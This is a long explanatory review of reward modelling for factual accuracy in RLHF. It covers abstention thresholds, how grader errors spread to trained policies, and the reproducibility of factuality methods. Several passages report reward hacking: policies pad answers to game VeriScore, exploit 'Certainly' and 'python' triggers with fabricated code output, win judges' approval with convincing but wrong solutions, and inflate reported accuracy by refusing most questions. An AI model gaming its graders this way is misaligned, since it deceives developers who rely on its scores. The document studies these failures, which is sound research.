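Instead of looking for separate signals after training, a developer can try to create them during training. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split the hidden state into two parts with a method called CausalRM. One part, $z^c$, should contain what matters for the reward. The other, $z^{nc}$, should contain irrelevant features such as length. Only $z^c$ feeds the score. The training objective is

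$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}^{c}_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}^{nc}_{\text{KL}} - \lambda_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, calculated from $z^c$. The two KL terms limit how much information each part can hold, and the reconstruction term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ requires the two parts together to preserve the original hidden state. The last term uses a second predictor, trained to predict people's choices from $z^{nc}$. The rest of the network is trained to make that predictor fail, which pushes anything useful for predicting preferences out of $z^{nc}$. The $\lambda$ values weight the terms.

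The method made reward models more reliable in several tests. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, CausalRM's accuracy was 66.2 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent for a standard reward model. In another test, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 per cent of the chosen answers in the training data and 20 per cent of the rejected ones. This lowered the standard model's average accuracy on test data of the same kind by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7.

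CausalRM sorts information by whether it helps predict which answer people chose, so these gains don't come from separating facts from values. Truth and tact both help predict the choice, so both belong in $z^c$. If labelers tend to believe confident falsehoods, confidence belongs there too. A fact that labelers never notice doesn't help predict their choices, so training would tend to push it into the part that the score can't use.

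This separation may not explain the result with the added phrase. If the phrase was added to each answer independently, the answer containing it was the chosen one in about 94 per cent of the training pairs where only one answer had it. The phrase therefore predicted the labels very well, and nothing in the objective would lead the network to treat it as noise. The limit on how much information $z^c$ can hold may have helped instead. InfoRM, an earlier method with a similar limit but no second part, lost only 4.0 points in the same test. To separate facts from preferences, a developer would need to supply information about which differences between answers are factual, which preference labels alone don't contain.

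## What a policy learns from a grader with gaps in its knowledge

A grader scores answers to training questions, but developers care about how the policy behaves on questions that nobody has graded. Some of the grader's errors carry over to those questions, and which ones do depends partly on whether the policy may abstain by answering "I don't know".

### When it pays to abstain

Suppose that a right answer earns a reward of $R$, a wrong one $W$, and an abstention $A$. If the policy has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $pR + (1-p)W$ on average. That is more than $A$ when

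$$p > \frac{A - W}{R - W}$$

If a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one 0 and abstaining 0.5, the policy should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If abstaining earns 0.85, it should answer only when it is more than 85 per cent likely to be right. If abstaining earns the same as a wrong answer, as in most exams, it should guess whenever it has any chance of being right.

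The probability that an answer is right is a factual matter, and evidence can show that an estimate of it is too high or too low. The threshold for giving the answer depends on a value judgment about how bad an error is compared with silence. A pharmacist and a quiz contestant could agree that an answer has an 80 per cent chance of being right, but it could be reasonable for only the contestant to give it.

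*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the threshold $t$ in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, which is 9 points when $t = 0.9$. With these rewards, the formula gives a threshold of $t$.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues trained policies from the same base model and changed only the reward for abstaining. Right answers earned 2 and wrong ones −3. When abstaining also earned −3, guessing had the higher expected reward at any nonzero chance of being right, and the policy increasingly guessed as questions became less familiar. When abstaining earned 0, guessing had the higher expected reward only above a 60% chance of being right, and the policy increasingly abstained instead. The difference came from the reward rather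 than from the policies' knowledge, since they shared a base model.

Language models don't exactly follow a rule of answering only when their confidence exceeds a threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) fitted a model's abstentions to its confidence and to the threshold in its instructions. Both predicted abstention, but a one-point increase in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point increase in the threshold.

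The formula also assumes that the reward depends on the truth. When a grader supplies the reward, the policy earns 1 for an answer that the grader accepts. Let $a$ be the chance that the grader accepts a right answer and $f$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If abstaining earns 0.5, answering pays when

$$pa + (1-p)f > 0.5$$

If the grader is so lenient that $f$ is above 0.5, an answer is worth giving even when it is certainly wrong. If the grader is so strict that $a$ is below 0.5, no answer is worth giving, even one that is certainly right.

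### What a single verdict teaches

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tracked graders' errors through 814 training runs. They trained two policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short factual questions from memory or abstain. An answer graded correct earned a reward of 1, an answer graded wrong earned 0, and abstaining earned 0.5. Each run used 750 questions from one of three datasets and tested the policy on about 750 others. They trained with GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

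The graders included an answer key, five LLM judges of roughly the policies' size, and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5. The five judges saw only the question and the answer, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Yue and Vance counted an answer as accepted if this probability was above a threshold. They also built artificial graders and chose by hand where these would err.

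When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the policy memorised that answer for that question but learned little that carried over to new questions. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained against it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. One artificial grader accepted an arbitrary 35 per cent of wrong answers, chosen by a formula that no policy could guess. After training, it accepted 83 to 85 per cent of its policy's wrong answers on the training questions but only 35 to 36 per cent on new ones, the rate expected by chance.

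Correct verdicts carried over to new questions almost as poorly. This is unsurprising for isolated facts, since learning one country's capital doesn't reveal another's. But a well-informed grader might still have taught the policy which of its own answers to trust. To test this, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to every new question from each untrained policy and made it abstain where the samples agreed least, matching the trained policy's abstention rate. Policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points out of 100 below this rule. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 above it, and those trained with a judge that saw the reference answer scored 1.0 above it, but neither gain was statistically clear.

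Training with these three graders corrected 1.5 to 2.0 answers per hundred and made 1.1 to 1.5 correct ones wrong. Some answers change under any grader, so Yue and Vance compared these changes with those under a grader that had been told no answers. They attribute the difference, 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points, to the grader's knowledge. They explain that a reward can only select among answers the policy already gives, and that the policy has no grader to consult on a new question. Training mostly let the policy judge its own uncertainty in one attempt instead of 32.

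### Twelve answers about former states

A grader's uncertainty about a whole kind of question did carry over to the policy. Yue and Vance wrote a test with 270 questions about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia, and 65 about the capitals of present-day countries. None of the questions was in the training data. Before training, Llama correctly answered 187 of the former-state questions and all 65 of the present-day ones.

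The table shows Llama's results on PopQA, a dataset of questions about people, places and works. The true reward is the training reward recomputed from the truth, on a scale of 0 to 100. The untrained policy scored 80.7.

| Grader | Abstentions on new questions | Wrong answers | True reward | Known former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 10% | 11% | 83.7 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7% | 12% | 84.2 | 0% |
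| Qwen judge with the reference answer | 11% | 9% | 85.9 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, cut at 0.50 | 1% | 18% | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, cut at 0.80 | 26% | 6% | 81.0 | 42% |
| Qwen judge, cut at 0.94 | 48% | 2% | 74.3 | 88% |
| Qwen judge, cut at 0.98 | 61% | Under 1% | 69.0 | 98% |

At the strictest cut, Llama refused to name 98 per cent of the former-state capitals it had known, but only 1 per cent of the present-day ones. Its training questions had included 17 about former states. It had answered 12 correctly, and the judge had rejected 11 of those answers.

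Training made the Llama policy decline to name capitals it could still recall. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", forcing it to give another answer, it got 94 per cent of the refused capitals right. Training did more damage in four Qwen runs that used an answer key that wrongly rejected many valid answers. The resulting policies abstained on everything, and when forced to answer, they were right 4 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent before training.

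Strictness alone explains part of the loss. An answer key that rejected right answers at random, often enough to produce about as many abstentions as the strict judges, cost Llama 50 per cent of the former-state capitals. To isolate the effect of the twelve training answers, Yue and Vance copied another judge's rejections into a fixed list and changed only the verdicts on those twelve:

| Former-state answers rejected, out of 12 | Capitals Llama refused | Capitals Qwen refused |
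|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The twelve verdicts mattered just as much with a more lenient grader that accepted about as many answers as the answer key did. Llama refused 5 per cent of the questions about capitals when that grader accepted all twelve answers and 90 per cent when it rejected them all. In both cases, Llama abstained on only 6 to 8 per cent of ordinary test questions, so a developer watching the overall abstention rate would not have noticed the difference.

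The condition for answering suggests why four rejections could be enough for Llama. A grader that rejects four of the twelve right answers, and nearly all the wrong ones, accepts answers to about 8 of the 17 former-state questions, or 47 per cent, just below the half that makes answering worthwhile. A policy that treats former states as a single kind of question would then do better to abstain on all of them. But this account doesn't fit Qwen's more gradual rise, and Yue and Vance found that a simple expected-reward rule didn't explain the differences between judges.

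The policies treated former and present-day states more differently than their judges did. Llama refused to give 62 to 95 per cent of the former-state capitals that a strict judge would have accepted, depending on the judge. It rarely refused to give a present-day capital, even where its judge would have rejected the answer. One judge rejected 84 per cent of Llama's right answers about former states and 46 per cent of those about present-day ones. The policy trained with that judge refused 89 per cent of questions about former states and 5 per cent of those about present-day ones.

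The harm extended beyond questions about capitals. On new questions of the form "In what country is X?", policies trained by strict judges refused to answer 83 per cent of those that Llama had answered confidently and correctly. The rate was 42 per cent for policies trained with random rejections of similar strictness, and 3 per cent for policies trained with the answer key.

Combining judges did not solve the problem. A majority vote of five judges distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than its members did, but when Yue and Vance made the vote as strict as a single judge, it rejected 10 of the 12 answers about former states for Llama and 11 for Qwen. The Llama policy then refused to give 95 per cent of the capitals, and the Qwen policy 85 per cent. The judges came from different developers but were uncertain about the same answers, so outvoting one of them rarely helped. A less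 strict vote would have rejected only 4 of the 12 answers for Llama and 2 for Qwen, but Yue and Vance did not train a policy with it.

### How strictness came to look like ignorance

The judge gave "Rome" a credence of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, but rejected it because the cutoff was about 0.98. The judge had the fact right and the trained policy had learned it, although anyone who saw only the judge's rejection or only the policy's refusals would conclude otherwise.

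Much of what looked like a gap in the judge's knowledge came from the cutoff score for accepting answers. A credence of 0.96 was reasonable, since the acceptance and error rates that Yue and Vance report for this judge imply that about 94 per cent of Llama's answers with scores between 0.94 and 0.98 were right. On another dataset, the judge could itself answer 67 per cent of the questions on which it had rejected Llama's right answers.

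Yue and Vance set the cut at 0.98 so that the judge would accept about 35 per cent of the untrained policy's answers. That cut would suit someone who thought a wrong answer was 49 times as bad as a right answer is good, since $0.98/0.02$ is 49, but nobody had made that judgment. The rewards they gave for answering and abstaining imply a threshold of only 0.5, so the same training run contained two very different standards of certainty.

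The researchers had a practical reason to raise the judge's acceptance threshold. At 0.50 the judge accepted 49 per cent of Llama's wrong answers, so almost any answer was worth giving and the policy hardly ever abstained. But 83 per cent of the untrained policy's answers were right. A grader that accepts only 37 per cent of all the policy's answers, as this judge did at its strictest threshold, must reject at least 55 per cent of the right ones, even if it has no gaps in its knowledge. Its knowledge affects only which right answers it rejects. This judge rejected those it was slightly less confident in, which were concentrated in particular kinds of question.

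So the judge's beliefs did contribute. At this threshold, it accepted 13 per cent of Llama's correct answers about former states and 86 per cent of those about present-day countries. The threshold turned what could be a small difference in the judge's confidence into the difference between full reward and none. Training the judge on more history would therefore address only the smaller part of the problem.

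Changing the reward for abstaining has a different effect from changing the cut. In a separate test, Yue and Vance left the Qwen judge's cut at 0.50 and raised the reward for "I don't know" from 0.5 to 0.85. They also had to stop the algorithm from rescaling rewards within each group, which would have cancelled the increase. Llama then refused only 1 per cent of the former-state capitals, but it gave wrong answers to 26 per cent of new questions, compared with 16 per cent for a policy trained with the answer key and the same reward for abstaining. The judge still accepted too many wrong answers for abstaining to earn more reward than guessing. For most of the judges, then, no setting was fully satisfactory, because a lenient cut let through false answers and a strict one made the policy refuse questions it could answer.

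### The policy as its own grader

If so little of a grader's knowledge carries over to new questions, a policy might do nearly as well without a knowledgeable grader. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers from the untrained policy for each training question. If at least 20 agreed, they treated that answer as correct. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know".

Across both policies and all three datasets, training with the policy's own vote scored 0.2 points below training with the answer key, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. Llama refused to name 11 per cent of the former-state capitals it knew, and Qwen 9 per cent. A policy's own vote isn't influenced by outside opinion about former states, but it does reflect any uncertainty the policy has.

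The vote serves as a measure of confidence, so it also needs a suitable threshold. Qwen was overconfident on TriviaQA. When 20 to 25 of its 32 samples agreed, they were right only 47 per cent of the time, so the vote rewarded more wrong answers than right ones. Policies trained with this vote scored 3.4 points below those trained with the answer key. Requiring 27 samples to agree closed the gap, but finding the right threshold requires some questions with known answers.

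A knowledgeable grader still helped. Compared with policies trained on their own vote, those graded by Sonnet scored 2.0 points higher and those graded by the judge with reference answers scored 3.1 points higher. Training with either grader also left the capitals almost unchanged. The comparison is mainly evidence against using judges of about the policy's own size, which added uncertainty but little knowledge.

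These results come from one recent preprint on short factual answers. The main policies had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and three smaller ones showed the same pattern more weakly. All the main runs used a KL penalty that kept the policy close to its starting point. Without it, between 22 and 94 per cent of answers to new questions changed, so the finding that knowledge survives may not hold for other training methods. Most comparisons rest on two to six runs, and the results sometimes varied widely. With the Qwen judge's cutoff at 0.80, Llama lost between 10 and 68 per cent of the capitals, depending on the run. Yue and Vance tried to test for the same effect in open-ended requests, but couldn't because the judges' rejections there didn't cluster by category.

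### When wrong answers share a form

Rewarded errors do spread to new questions when they depend on the form of an answer rather than its content. One judge in Yue and Vance's study favoured full sentences, and Llama began writing them on new questions too. More generally, *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls a grader's error random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on some other property, such as a keyword. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but not random ones.

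In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted systematic errors in a grader of arithmetic problems. When the grader rejected right answers that used a certain formatting mark, the policy stopped using the mark and eventually did about as well as usual. False acceptances did lasting harm. When the grader accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the policy stopped improving. When it accepted any answer containing "python", the policy began to write code with made-up output, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero. The grader's overall error rate did not predict which of these would happen.

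False rejections were mostly harmless there but harmful in Yue and Vance's experiments. The option to abstain probably explains much of the difference. A policy can rewrite a rejected sum in another format, but it has no other way to name Rome, and answering "I don't know" is a safer way to earn reward.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied how fast a policy learns to exploit a judge's false acceptances. The pace may depend on the gap in ability between policy and judge, in which case a judge far ahead of its policy should take longer to exploit, or it may depend on the judge's quality alone. Wang trained two small policies on school mathematics problems with eight judges, none of which had access to the correct answers. The reward was the judge's calibrated credence, with no threshold and no option to abstain.

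The judges came to accept more answers, but the policies did not become measurably more accurate. In one combination, the share of new answers that the judge accepted rose from 57 to 91 per cent while accuracy fell from 33 to 25 per cent. A typical false answer set out every step of a problem correctly and then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. When Wang instead rewarded answers for matching the correct ones, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even then, so the judges alone can't explain its lack of progress.

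The false acceptances carried over to new problems here, unlike the memorised wrong answers in Yue and Vance's study. This is probably because a policy can reuse a convincing way of writing solutions on any problem, but can use a wrong capital to answer only one question.

Wang had chosen two comparisons in advance to separate the accounts, and both went against the gap account. In one, a judge with 6.3 times as many parameters as its policy lost half its ability to reject wrong answers 3.5 times sooner than a better judge with only 4.9 times as many. Over all 12 combinations of judge and policy, judges with a higher initial AUC lost less of this ability by the end (correlation −0.69). But 12 combinations were too few to rule out the gap account. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the study provides little evidence about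 policies that know much more than their judges. Initial AUC also didn't fully predict the loss. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters facing the same policy, the loss ranged from 37 per cent for Qwen to 85 per cent for OLMo.

### Looking for questions that neither model knows

A reward model's behavior outside its knowledge depends on how the unfamiliar examples in its training data were labeled. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether an answer was correct. When all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, the model increasingly predicted "correct" for anything unfamiliar, and when they were all incorrect, it predicted the opposite. The researchers conclude that overestimated rewards do more harm than underestimated ones and recommend a cautious reward model. The lost capitals show that too much caution can also do harm once the policy can abstain.

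A developer would rather find the unfamiliar questions before training and ask people about them. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, look for them where policy and reward model disagree. They sample several answers to a prompt and compute a conflict score for each:

$$\left|\frac{r(x,y) - \mu_r}{\sigma_r} - \frac{\log \pi(y \mid x) - \mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi}\right|$$

The first fraction is how far the answer's reward lies above or below the average for that prompt, in standard deviations. The second is the same quantity for the log of the probability the policy gives the answer. An answer two standard deviations above average in reward and one below average in log probability scores 3. A second measure compares how the reward model and the policy rank all the answers. People label the prompts with strong conflict on both measures, and their labels are used to improve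 the reward model.

Liu and colleagues divide conflicts into two kinds. In "complementary knowledge", one model has information that the other lacks, and the reward may correct the policy. In "shared ignorance", neither model has much relevant information, and the reward may push the policy in an arbitrary direction. The conflict score can't distinguish the two kinds, so Liu and colleagues send both for review.

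The experiments tested the method on helpfulness and safety rather than factual questions, using a stronger reward model or GPT-4o in place of people. On helpfulness, an independent reward model gave an average score of −2.32 after ordinary training, 1.03 after training with extra labels on randomly chosen answers, and 3.36 after training with the same number of labels on high-conflict answers. Targeting high-conflict answers therefore seems to help. However, when a stricter conflict threshold reduced the number of answers labeled, scores improved for both the targeted and the random selections, so something unexplained besides the choice of answers must have affected them.

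The method could have flagged the questions about the capitals of former states. Llama answered "Rome" in all 32 samples for the Roman Empire, while strict judges rejected most correct answers to these questions. Yue and Vance recommend that developers run a similar check before training by counting how often the judge rejects the policy's most consistent answers to each kind of question.

But the method can't flag mistakes that the policy and the reward model share, since the two agree on those. Liu and colleagues treat agreement as low-risk because they assume a strong base policy.

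## Rewards that check facts, and whether they work

When a policy and its reward model share a mistake, the correction has to come from outside both. A factuality reward provides it by checking answers against documents or an answer key. In the formula $r = wp + s$, the result of this check replaces the grader's own credence $p$, and the developer sets the weight $w$. For a one-line answer, the check can be a comparison with the key. A long answer may contain thirty claims, some true and some false, and combining the results into one number requires several decisions that the documents don't determine.

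### From a long answer to one number

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for computing a factuality reward. A language model splits the answer into claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information. A search tool looks for passages about each claim, and a verifier, usually another language model, decides whether the passages support it. A formula then turns the verdicts into a reward. VeriScore, a 2024 version of this procedure, checks each claim against ten web search results.

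Splitting the answer into claims involves a judgment about what matters. In a biography, a wrong profession and a wrong year for a minor prize each count as one false claim. Designers also disagree about which claims to keep. SAFE, another 2024 method, removes claims irrelevant to the question. VeriScore's designers objected that this step also removes many claims worth checking, so VeriScore keeps them.

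Graders differ in how they treat claims for which they find no evidence. VeriScore counts such claims as unsupported, so a true statement about an obscure person gets the same label as an invented one. Other graders penalise only claims that the documents contradict, so both statements pass. A developer choosing between these rules has to decide whether it is worse to penalise true claims or to accept invented ones.

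The last step is to combine the verdicts. If the evidence supports $S$ of an answer's $T$ claims, the answer's precision is $P = S/T$. Precision doesn't measure how much information the answer contains, so many methods also measure recall, $R_K = \min(1, S/K)$, which rises with each supported claim up to a target of $K$. The harmonic mean of the two, $2PR_K/(P+R_K)$, is called F1@K. The table below shows four rewards for four invented answers. The all-or-nothing column assumes that the documents contradict every unsupported claim.

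| Answer | $S/T$ | $S/(1+T)$ | F1@20 | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 claim, supported | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 10 claims, 8 supported | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 50 claims, 40 supported | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0 |
| The 10-claim answer plus 10 true statements about something else | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0 |

Every column uses the same verdicts on the claims, but precision and the all-or-nothing reward rank the one-claim answer first, while the other two rank the padded answer first. The ranking also depends on the target, since with $K$ at 100 instead of 20, the 50-claim answer scores 0.53 and the padded one only 0.30. Someone has to decide how much to reward detail and how much to penalize errors, and evidence about the world doesn't help with either decision.

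### Adding a check to a preference score

The simplest way to join a check to a preference score is to add them. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, write the total as

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is an ordinary reward model's score, each $a_i$ is the result of a check, and $A_x$ is the set of checks that suit the prompt. In their system, RewardAgent, a language model reads the prompt and chooses between a fact check and a test of explicit instructions such as length limits. ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 labelled outputs, supplies the preference score.

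To save on searches, the fact check works on two answers at once. A language model lists the factual differences between them, writes queries about those differences, gathers evidence and gives each answer a 0 or a 1. The evidence can come from a search engine or from the model's own parametric knowledge. Peng and colleagues tested both with GPT-4o mini, on the chat section of RM-Bench and the knowledge section of JudgeBench:

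| Grader | RM-Bench, normal | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM alone | 76.7% | 34.6% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 60.5% | 15.0% | 51.9% |
| RewardAgent, own knowledge | 86.0% | 60.2% | 68.2% |
| RewardAgent, search engine | 84.2% | 59.7% | 60.7% |

The best version used no outside information, so its gains probably come from making GPT-4o mini use knowledge it already had. When Peng and colleagues replaced the step-by-step fact check with a direct score from the same model, accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 73.1 to 54.0 per cent. This fits the earlier finding that judges often miss errors they have the knowledge to catch. The version with a search engine did slightly worse, and Peng and colleagues suspect this was because of irrelevant search results.

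They also used RewardAgent to train a policy, Zephyr-7B, by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Before this training, the policy scored 54.8 per cent on TriviaQA. Training on its own answers as ranked by ArmoRM lowered the score to 51.6 per cent, while training on the same kind of data ranked by RewardAgent raised it slightly, to 55.3 per cent. On this test, then, the check mainly prevented a loss. On TruthfulQA, both kinds of training raised the score, from 39.5 per cent to 44.4 with ArmoRM and 48.5 with RewardAgent.

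Peng and colleagues set $\lambda$ and every $w_i$ to 1 and note that other weights might suit other uses. The effect of equal weights depends on how widely the preference scores vary. Passing the fact check decides nearly every comparison if two answers typically differ by 0.1 in preference score, but almost none if they typically differ by 5.

FLAME, a method from 2024, classifies each prompt by whether it asks for facts, instead of adding the two scores. For a factual prompt it prefers the answer with the higher precision, and for any other prompt it uses a reward for following instructions. No one has to decide how to weigh false claims against style, but the classifier has to assign a single category to requests that are only partly factual, such as a bedtime story about a real volcano. FLAME also changes the supervised fine-tuning that comes first, in which a policy learns to imitate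 example answers. On factual prompts the examples are the policy's own answers instead of human ones, because imitating facts it hasn't learned could teach it to make things up.

### Paying only for answers without errors

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use an all-or-nothing reward. A verifier, Qwen3-32B, checks the whole answer against eight passages retrieved from web pages that the researchers collected beforehand for each prompt. The reward is 0 if the verifier finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. Checking the whole answer at once instead of claim by claim made scoring two to four times faster.

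They trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and compared it with using the continuous VeriScore measure or an LLM judge's rating of overall quality as rewards. The table gives the share of false claims in long answers, averaged over two tests, and the share of wrong answers to short questions from PopQA. AlpacaEval measures how often an LLM judge prefers the policy's answers over a fixed set of answers, adjusted for length.

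| Training reward | False claims, long answers | Wrong answers, PopQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 71.2% | 54.7% |
| LLM judge's rating | 65.4% | 68.8% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 43.6% | 42.2% |
| All or nothing | 37.5% | 26.8% | 53.9% |

Rewarding overall quality made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 on a 10-point scale. Both fact-checking rewards cut false claims by a third or more, but VeriScore also made AlpacaEval results much worse. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that policies exploited VeriScore by adding true but irrelevant information and by falling back on trivially true generalities.

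The KL penalty helps explain why the all-or-nothing reward did less damage. With this penalty, the best policy scales each answer's original probability according to its reward. Every passing answer has a reward of 1 and gets the same boost, so in theory passing answers that differ in style or detail keep their original probabilities relative to each other.

Short answers still have an advantage because they pass more often. If each claim independently has a 90 per cent chance of passing the check, an answer with five claims passes 59 per cent of the time and one with twenty passes 12 per cent. After training, biographies averaged 13.6 claims, down from 30.0, although the average number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. When the KL penalty was too weak, the policy wrote answers too short to be useful.

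"I don't know" earns 1, the same as a right answer, because it contradicts nothing. A wrong answer earns 0, so the formula from the previous section gives a threshold of 1, and the reward alone never favours answering unless the policy is certain. Only the KL penalty keeps it answering. The trained policy abstained on 55.2 per cent of PopQA questions, and the share of its attempted answers that were right rose from 22.3 to 40.2 per cent. When the researchers made it answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6 per cent, compared with 20.2 per cent before training. As in Yue and Vance's experiments, training changed when the policy answered and left its knowledge about the same.

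Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training whenever a score on one of their tests of general ability fell by more than 10 per cent. This rule helped to protect some of the scores they report, which weakens the evidence that training preserved general abilities.

### Setting a price for abstaining

An all-or-nothing reward can't distinguish a wrong answer from an abstention. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a right answer +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. It trains with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. If one answer is wrong and another is "I don't know", giving both −1 provides no reason to favour either. Giving the abstention 0 makes the algorithm favour it over the wrong answer. If the group also contains a right answer, that answer still scores higher than the abstention.

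The policy, Llama 3.1 8B, was trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other sets. When it could read retrieved documents, the average share of wrong answers fell from 54.1 to 18.8 per cent, and the share of right ones rose from 37.7 to 44.4 per cent. Without documents, wrong answers fell from 53.1 to 20.5 per cent, but right ones also fell slightly, from 32.1 to 31.0 per cent. The reward taught the policy to use retrieved documents better and to decline more questions when it had none, but it didn't teach it new facts.

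Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. The table shows the results on CRAG with retrieved documents. The threshold comes from the formula in the previous section, and the last column gives the score recalculated for a user who values an abstention at half a right answer.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold for answering | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right minus wrong | Score if abstaining is worth half |
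|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% | 30.8 | 38.5 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% | 34.7 | 51.6 |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance. But they measure success as right answers minus wrong ones, which also counts an abstention as 0. For the user in the last column, a training reward of 0.5 does better. The experiment therefore shows that the policy responds to the reward for abstaining roughly as the formula predicts, but it can't establish what that reward should be.

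The reward also depends on a competent verifier. When Wei and colleagues used a simple rule instead of a language model to judge the answers, the policy abstained on nearly every question. It answered 3.6 per cent of questions wrongly and almost none correctly. A verifier that often rejects correct answers because of their wording makes abstaining the better choice, as the strict judges in the previous section did.

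### An independent reproduction

All of these results come from the teams that designed the methods. Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods independently. FLAME is one of them. These are the others:

- FactAlign labels each answer desirable if its F1@100 is above the policy's own average, and labels individual sentences too. It trains the policy on these labels rather than on pairs.
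- *KnowRL* (2025) adds up rewards for format, correctness and factuality. According to Amatya and colleagues, a right answer earns 2, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 1, so on correctness alone, answering pays only above a two-thirds chance of being right.
- FactGRPO rewards $S/(1+T)$, with smaller terms for detail and relevance, after a long chain of reasoning.
- FAITH estimates whether the policy knows the answer, writes that estimate into the prompt, and gives a reward between −2 and 2 that depends on it.

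Amatya and colleagues first rebuilt each method in its original setting, as closely as the released code and data allowed.

| Method | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Factual precision of biographies, gain over ordinary training | +5.6 points | +2.6 points |
| FLAME | Helpfulness win rate against ordinary training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign | Change in F1@100 after retraining | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
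| KnowRL | SimpleQA accuracy, leaving out refusals | 1.9% to 4.6% | 2.0% to 5.7% |
| FactGRPO | Precision of biographies | 25.9% to 47.1% | 35.8% to 36.9% |
| FAITH | Average gain in precision, without its retrieval stage | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

None of the five reproduced in full. FLAME's gain in factuality held up at about half the published size, but its claim to improve factuality without reducing helpfulness did not. The gain came mostly from avoiding a loss, since ordinary DPO lowered the precision of biographies from 53.9 to 51.6 per cent, while FLAME's version lowered it only from 54.6 to 54.2. The helpfulness result is less certain because the original reward models weren't available and the original judge had been retired, so the researchers used substitutes.

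The FactAlign row understates how well the method works. The retraining left out a mixture of general preference data, and the original paper had also found a small drop in performance without it. When Amatya and colleagues tested the released FactAlign policy, it scored 2.7 points higher than the model it was trained from. It made 19 per cent fewer unsupported claims and 6 per cent more supported ones, with about the same number of claims per answer, which is the kind of improvement a factuality reward should produce.

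KnowRL has the opposite problem. Its reproduced score was higher than the published one, but the measure excludes refusals. On 500 SimpleQA questions, the policy's refusal rate rose from 10 to 93 per cent, and its right answers fell from nine to two. The reported accuracy still nearly tripled, from nine right out of 449 attempts (2.0 per cent) to two out of 35 (5.7 per cent).

The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each of the five methods and tested the resulting models on the same questions. In the biography columns of this table, a claim counts as correct only if it is both supported and relevant to the prompt.

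| Policy | TruthfulQA accuracy | Claims per biography | Correct claims per biography | Precision | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.6% | 27.6 | 10.6 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 23.5 | 9.7 | 0.294 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 27.1 | 10.4 | 0.284 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 29.8 | 10.0 | 0.237 | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 25.4 | 9.0 | 0.301 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.372 | 0.036 |

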